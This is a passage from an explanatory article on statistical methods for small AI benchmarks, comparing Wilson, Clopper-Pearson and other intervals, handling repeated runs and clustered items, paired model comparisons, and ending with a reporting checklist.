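The bootstrap does no better than the Wald interval, for a similar reason. If a model answers every item correctly, every new sample drawn from its results is also perfect, so the interval has zero width. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals had poor coverage, even with 10,000 resamples each time.

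Average coverage depends on which true accuracies a study includes. Seven of Arawjo's 12 pass rates are at most 10% or at least 90%, where the Wald interval performs worst. In that study, the Wald interval's average coverage rises from 69.1% at 15 items to 91.3% at 100, slightly below the 92.5% that Bowyer and colleagues found with evenly spread accuracies.

Wilson's worst-case coverage of 90.8% is the lowest among the settings Arawjo tried, which included pass rates only up to 98%. At every sample size in the study, the deep dip in Wilson coverage occurs at a pass rate above 98%, so the simulation did not cover it. The 95.0% for Clopper-Pearson agrees with a mathematical guarantee that holds for every pass rate.

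Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. The Jeffreys interval did about equally well, but Arawjo preferred a non-Bayesian method for consistency. Clopper-Pearson intervals were 10% wider than Wilson intervals on average, but the two were closer on the interval score Arawjo reports, which adds to the width a penalty of 40 times the distance by which an interval misses the true value. Lower scores are better, and the averages were 0.244 for Wilson, 0.248 for Clopper-Pearson and 0.441 for Wald. Clopper-Pearson's smaller penalty for misses therefore offsets most of its extra width.

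In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (June 2026), Anglin leans towards the third of the intervals that Brown and colleagues recommended. The study covers researchers who use language models to sort texts into categories, where one measure of success is recall, the share of relevant texts that the model finds. Recall is a proportion like benchmark accuracy, so the same intervals apply. Anglin tested true values from 50% to 95% and samples of 10 to 250. With fewer than 50 cases and a high true value, Wald coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower. Even with true values of 50% to 70%, coverage was often around 92.5%.

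The Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals all did much better, and Anglin considers each reasonable. Wilson and Agresti-Coull were slightly narrower, and Clopper-Pearson had slightly higher coverage. Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull because it is simple and needs much less computation than a bootstrap. These are weak reasons to choose it over Wilson's interval, which is also a single formula and never goes above 100%. But Anglin's results show that an evaluator who already uses Agresti-Coull would gain little coverage by switching.

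### Choosing between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson

For routine reporting, such as the error bars in a table of benchmark scores, the evidence favors Wilson. Its coverage averages close to 95%, so a reader who looks at many such error bars can treat the 95% label as roughly accurate. Wilson intervals are also narrower than Clopper-Pearson intervals in most cases, and their coverage falls well below 95% only when the true accuracy is very near 0 or 100%.

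Clopper-Pearson is the better choice when someone will rely on one particular interval and missing the true accuracy would have serious consequences, such as when a developer has to show a regulator that a failure rate is below an agreed threshold. Wilson's average coverage over many possible accuracies doesn't guarantee adequate coverage in such a case, because the model under test has only one true accuracy, which may lie where Wilson coverage is low.

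Which interval performs better also depends on the claim being made. On a 20-item test, the Wilson lower limit never exceeds 83.9%, so if a model's true accuracy is higher than that, the interval can miss it only by having an upper limit that is too low. A claim that a model rarely fails relies on the lower limit for accuracy, where the two methods differ little. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.26% with the two-sided Wilson interval and 1.22% with Clopper-Pearson.

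To show that a model fails at least a certain share of the time, an evaluator needs the lower limit of the interval for its failure rate. After one failure in 20 trials, that limit is 0.9% for Wilson and 0.1% for Clopper-Pearson. A model with a true failure rate of 0.8% would fail at least once in 20 trials about 15% of the time, and each time the Wilson interval would wrongly exclude the true rate.

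*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* shows that, on a benchmark of n items, the Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than the Wilson interval by about 1/n on average, whatever the true accuracy or confidence level. That is five percentage points at 20 items, one point at 100 and a third of a point at 300. The formula is an approximation for large n and overstates the difference when accuracy is close to 100%. For 18 correct answers out of 20, the actual difference is about three points, and for 40 out of 41 it is 0.6 points.

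For a true accuracy of 95%, the same paper calculates that Clopper-Pearson needs 329 items to give an interval with an expected total width of five points, while Wilson needs about 300. Running 30 more items is a significant expense on a benchmark where each one costs hundreds of dollars. If the set of results is already fixed, using Clopper-Pearson only makes the error bars slightly wider.

With 1,000 items, the choice of interval hardly matters unless the score is almost perfect or almost zero. For 900 correct answers, the Wilson interval is 88.0% to 91.7%, and even the Wald interval is 88.1% to 91.9%. On small benchmarks, the number of items affects the width far more than the choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson does. Anglin calculates that, at a true accuracy of 90%, an Agresti-Coull interval needs 40 items to extend no more than 10 points either side of its center, 145 items for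 5 points and 562 for 2.5.

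## When is a binomial interval the wrong tool, and what should evaluators report?

Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume n independent results with a single probability of success. Evaluations often don't fit these assumptions. An evaluator may run every item ten times, use items that share a passage, or want to know whether one model beats another on the same items. Putting the number of correct answers and n into the usual formula can then give a badly wrong answer. Even for a single run of unrelated items, the interval may describe a different quantity from the one the evaluator wants to estimate.

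### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey, et al., AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is expected performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy is expected performance on the wider population of similar items. A law firm choosing a model needs generalized accuracy, because its own contracts won't be in the benchmark.

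Suppose a model always answers the same 24 of 30 items correctly and always fails the other six. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80% on every run. The Wilson interval for 24 out of 30 is 62.7% to 90.5%, which is far too wide for a quantity the evaluator already knows. The interval is sensible for generalized accuracy, since another 30 items might have included more or fewer that the model can't solve.

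Most models fall between this extreme and pure chance. Let x be the probability that the model gets a particular item right. If the items are a random sample, the variance of a single result has two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of x(1 − x) + variance of x

The first part is luck in answering, and the second is luck in which items ended up in the benchmark. Only the first matters for benchmark accuracy, but the simple-average method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, includes both. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example where x is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Luck in answering then contributes 1/6 to the variance, and the choice of items contributes 1/12. For one run, a simple-average interval for benchmark accuracy is therefore about 22% wider than it should be in this example.

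The binomial model holds for generalized accuracy even if the items differ greatly in difficulty, because a randomly drawn item, run once, has probability p of being answered correctly. The Wilson interval therefore suits generalized accuracy if the items resemble a random sample and each is run only once.

NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. The simplest ones estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item, and treat the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. Keller and colleagues applied them to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower intervals.

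The mixed models also show where the variation comes from. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about a table of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. Their answers to any one penguin question were fairly consistent, but some questions were much harder than others. The fallacy questions were more alike in difficulty and the answers less consistent, so repeated runs would help more there.

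This extra precision depends on additional assumptions, though the models provide some ways to check them. Arawjo points out that mixed models are hard to fit to small samples, and that Keller and colleagues themselves see limits to any non-Bayesian method on very small benchmarks. For one model and 20 or 30 items, a Wilson interval labelled as an estimate of generalized accuracy is more practical.

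### Repeated runs and clustered items

Suppose a model answers 30 items ten times each and gets 240 of the 300 answers right. Entering k = 240 and n = 300 gives a Wilson interval of 75.1% to 84.1%. But a model that solves an item once will probably solve it again, so the 300 results contain much less information about other items than results from 300 separate questions would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which Anglin applies to language-model evaluation:

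design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the number of results in each group, here ten runs of one item. The correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If ρ is 0.75, an illustrative value, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.75. Dividing the 300 results by 7.75 gives about 39 effective trials. Using that number as n in the Wilson formula, with p̂ still at 80%, widens the interval to 65.0%–89.6%.

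The first run gives 30 effective trials, and the next nine runs together add fewer than nine. With this correlation, the total cannot exceed 30/0.75, or 40, however many runs are added. Repetition helps more when answers are less consistent. In Miller's evenly spread case, where ρ is one third, a second run cuts the variance by a third and four runs halve it, but the reduction cannot exceed two thirds.

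The interval of 75.1% to 84.1%, which is too narrow for generalized accuracy, is too wide for benchmark accuracy. The benchmark's items are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers, and averaging ten runs removes most of it. In the example, the interval for benchmark accuracy would be roughly 78% to 82%.

Evaluators sometimes lower a model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to get steadier scores. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that low temperature. If a model gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time, setting the temperature to zero can raise that to 100%, and it can lower a 40% chance to zero. This removes the randomness within each item but increases the differences between items, which repeated runs can't reduce.

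Items that share a source cause the same problem as repeated runs. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and the arithmetic test MGSM puts the same problems into several languages. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for pairs of results in the same cluster:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s is the score on an item, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If a model tends to do well on some passages and badly on others, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With Anthropic's models, Miller found that it grew by a factor of 1.10 on RACE-H and 3.05 on DROP, which are both reading tests, and by 1.88 on MGSM, so the 2,500 MGSM questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

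A benchmark with thousands of questions can still have a small effective sample size. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules, and they estimate an effective sample size of about 130. At 74% accuracy, using that number instead of the question count increases the margin of error from about 1 percentage point to about 7.5. The top three models were within one point of each other, and rule-level tests could not distinguish them.

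Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters to be reliable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that on small datasets, intervals based on these standard errors covered the true accuracy too rarely, as Wald intervals did. One reason is that when a model gets a perfect score, every deviation from the average is zero, so both intervals have zero width. In their test, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size, and they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian alternative.

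Anglin has since tested an interval that puts the effective sample size into the Wilson or Agresti-Coull formula. A further correction for the small number of clusters multiplies the effective sample size by (z/t)², where z is 1.96 and t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For the 30 items run ten times, this reduces the effective sample size from 38.7 to 35.6, and the Wilson interval becomes 64.2% to 89.9%.

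Anglin simulated a text classifier that was right 90% of the time on average, with 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 3 or about 30 texts. With both corrections, coverage was close to 95%. For 20 people with about 30 texts each, the second correction raised Agresti-Coull coverage from 93.0% to 94.7%. But the correlation within each person's texts was only about 0.1. Repeated runs of one item can be far more strongly correlated, so the method still needs testing on them.

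It also fails when the score is perfect, because ρ can't be estimated from results that never vary. If all 300 answers are right, the cautious choice is to count only the 30 items, which gives a Wilson lower limit of 88.6%. Treating the answers as 300 independent trials would give 98.7%.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A gets 26 of 30 items right and model B gets 20. Their Wilson intervals are 70.3% to 94.7% and 48.8% to 80.8%. The two overlap, and many readers would conclude that the difference could be chance. But overlapping intervals don't settle the matter, especially when both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison looks at the results item by item:

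| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 19 | 7 |
| A wrong | 1 | 3 |

The models had the same result on 22 items, which provide no evidence about which model is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other eight. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1, in either direction, which is 2 × (1 + 8)/256, or 0.070. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The mid-p version halves the weight of the observed split, as the mid-P interval does, and gives 0.039.

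Choosing between the exact and mid-p tests is like choosing between Clopper-Pearson and Wilson. With eight disagreements, the exact test rejects equality only for a split of 8 to 0, which equally good models would produce 0.8% of the time. The mid-p test also rejects equality for a split of 7 to 1, so it would wrongly reject equality 7.0% of the time. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for a single comparison on 15 to 100 items, based on simulations covering many settings. Since the two versions disagree here, the evaluator should have chosen one before seeing the results.

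The same two scores could have come from a different table. If A alone had solved ten items and B alone four, the mid-p value would be 0.12. If A had solved everything B did and six more, it would be 0.016. The headline scores aren't enough to run this test, which is a good reason to publish results for each item.

An interval for the difference is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the gap might be. A reader who has only the two scores must treat them as independent. One suitable method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention, is Newcombe's hybrid score interval. It combines the two Wilson intervals and puts A's lead between −1.6 and 39.6 points. With the full table, the Bonett-Price interval can use the pairing. It adds one imaginary item to each kind of disagreement, then applies a Wald formula to the differences:

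- A alone is right on (7 + 1)/(30 + 2) = 25% of items, and B alone on (1 + 1)/(30 + 2) = 6.25%.
- The adjusted difference is 18.75 points.
- Its standard error is √((0.25 + 0.0625 − 0.1875²)/32), or 9.3 points.

The interval runs from 0.5 to 37.0 points. It only just excludes zero, so A is probably better, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

Bowyer and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method for paired results in 2025. It estimates each model's true accuracy and the correlation between the models' answers to the same item. To do this, it draws 10,000 random sets of these values and weights each set by how well it fits the data. In their simulations, its intervals had much better coverage on small datasets than normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals. They recommended it because it gives narrower intervals than a Bayesian method that ignores the pairing.

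Arawjo compared this Bayesian method with the Bonett-Price interval in 2026. Bonett-Price had better worst-case coverage, fewer false positives and a much shorter running time, and the Bayesian method deteriorated above about 125 items. Arawjo used only 300 simulated datasets per setting for paired intervals, so a coverage estimate near 95% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and small differences in worst-case coverage could be noise. Bonett-Price still looks like the better default, partly because it is simple enough to compute by hand.

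Evaluators who compare many systems also need to correct for the number of comparisons. Arawjo gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs. If all 40 combinations were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 39 "significant" differences on average.

Small benchmarks can also miss real differences. Miller gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a significance test would detect 80% of the time. Under one set of plausible assumptions, that difference is 13.2 points for one run of 198 questions and 7.5 points for ten runs. With 30 questions, it is about 34 points for one run and 19 points for ten runs. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so the figures for 30 questions are rough, but they show that a non-significant result on a benchmark this small is weak evidence that two models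 are equally good.

### Errors that these intervals leave out

Binomial intervals don't correct for wrong answer keys, leaked questions, biased graders, or items that don't represent the tasks of interest. Adding more items of the same kind narrows the interval around the wrong value. When a language model grades the answers, Arawjo recommends having people grade a random subset and using their grades to correct the estimate, a technique called prediction-powered inference. This correction is needed even when the model usually agrees with human graders, because its remaining errors may favor one of the systems under test.

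Unrepresentative items are harder to fix after the fact. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 7.0% chose their items exclusively by random sampling. Another 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to obtain. For such benchmarks, an interval for generalized accuracy depends on the assumption that the items are similar enough to a random sample.

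### Current practice and guidance

The same review found that 16.0% of the papers it covered, from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is widely repeated, and Arawjo describes it as the share that report "any statistics", which is slightly broader than what Bean and colleagues measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that many comparisons therefore lack the analysis needed to support a strong claim, though this doesn't mean that all the reported differences are noise.

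The figure doesn't cover papers from 2025 or 2026, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The problem extends beyond computer science. In an informal search of psychology articles that reported how well language models classified text, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

Miller's 2024 paper made five recommendations: compute standard errors, cluster them where questions are related, reduce noise by resampling answers or using the model's answer probabilities, compare models question by question, and calculate in advance what difference the test could detect. These are all useful on small benchmarks, except for the standard error formula, which produces the Wald interval. Miller had larger tests in mind and suggested that new ones have at least 1,000 questions. An evaluator with 30 items can replace the Wald interval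 with Wilson's and follow the other advice.

Official guidance is less specific about methods. On January 30, 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, one of the draft's three sections covers analyzing and reporting results. In July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the draft.

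That network's members are nine countries and the European Union. In its guidance, the network asks evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, to run several trials per item, and to use power analysis where possible when choosing the number of items. It doesn't specify which interval to use. It suggests, as a starting point, adjusting prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the items and saving the other 20% to 30% for the final result. This prevents evaluators from tuning a model to the test, but it leaves only 20 to 30 items from a benchmark of 100, and the choice of interval matters most when there are so few items.

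Lee and Kang (2026) already report suitable intervals in *LatentMD*, a study of how often language models break the formatting of documents containing code blocks. They use Wilson intervals throughout, including 97.9% to 100% for conditions where all 180 outputs failed, and their scoring tool prints Wilson intervals for anyone who tests another model. They present the intervals only as descriptions of uncertainty over prompts. This caution is appropriate because the 180 prompts come from one template filled with 15 tasks in each of 12 languages and formats, so the results may well be correlated.

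### A reporting checklist

- State whether the score estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, as Keller and colleagues recommend.
- Give the number of correct answers, items, runs per item and clusters. Miller suggests printing the question and cluster counts beside the score.
- Name the interval method and its nominal level. For one run of unrelated items, Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo both support Wilson.
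- For repeated runs or clustered items, use an effective sample size with Anglin's correction for few clusters, and report the correlation.
- For two models on the same items, publish the four counts and an interval for the difference. Say how many comparisons were made in total and how the analysis corrected for them.
- Before running the test, calculate the smallest difference it could reliably detect, following Miller and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
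- Describe how the items were chosen and any checks for leaked questions, both of which are on the checklist by Bean and colleagues. If a language model did the grading, compare its grades with human ones on a representative sample.
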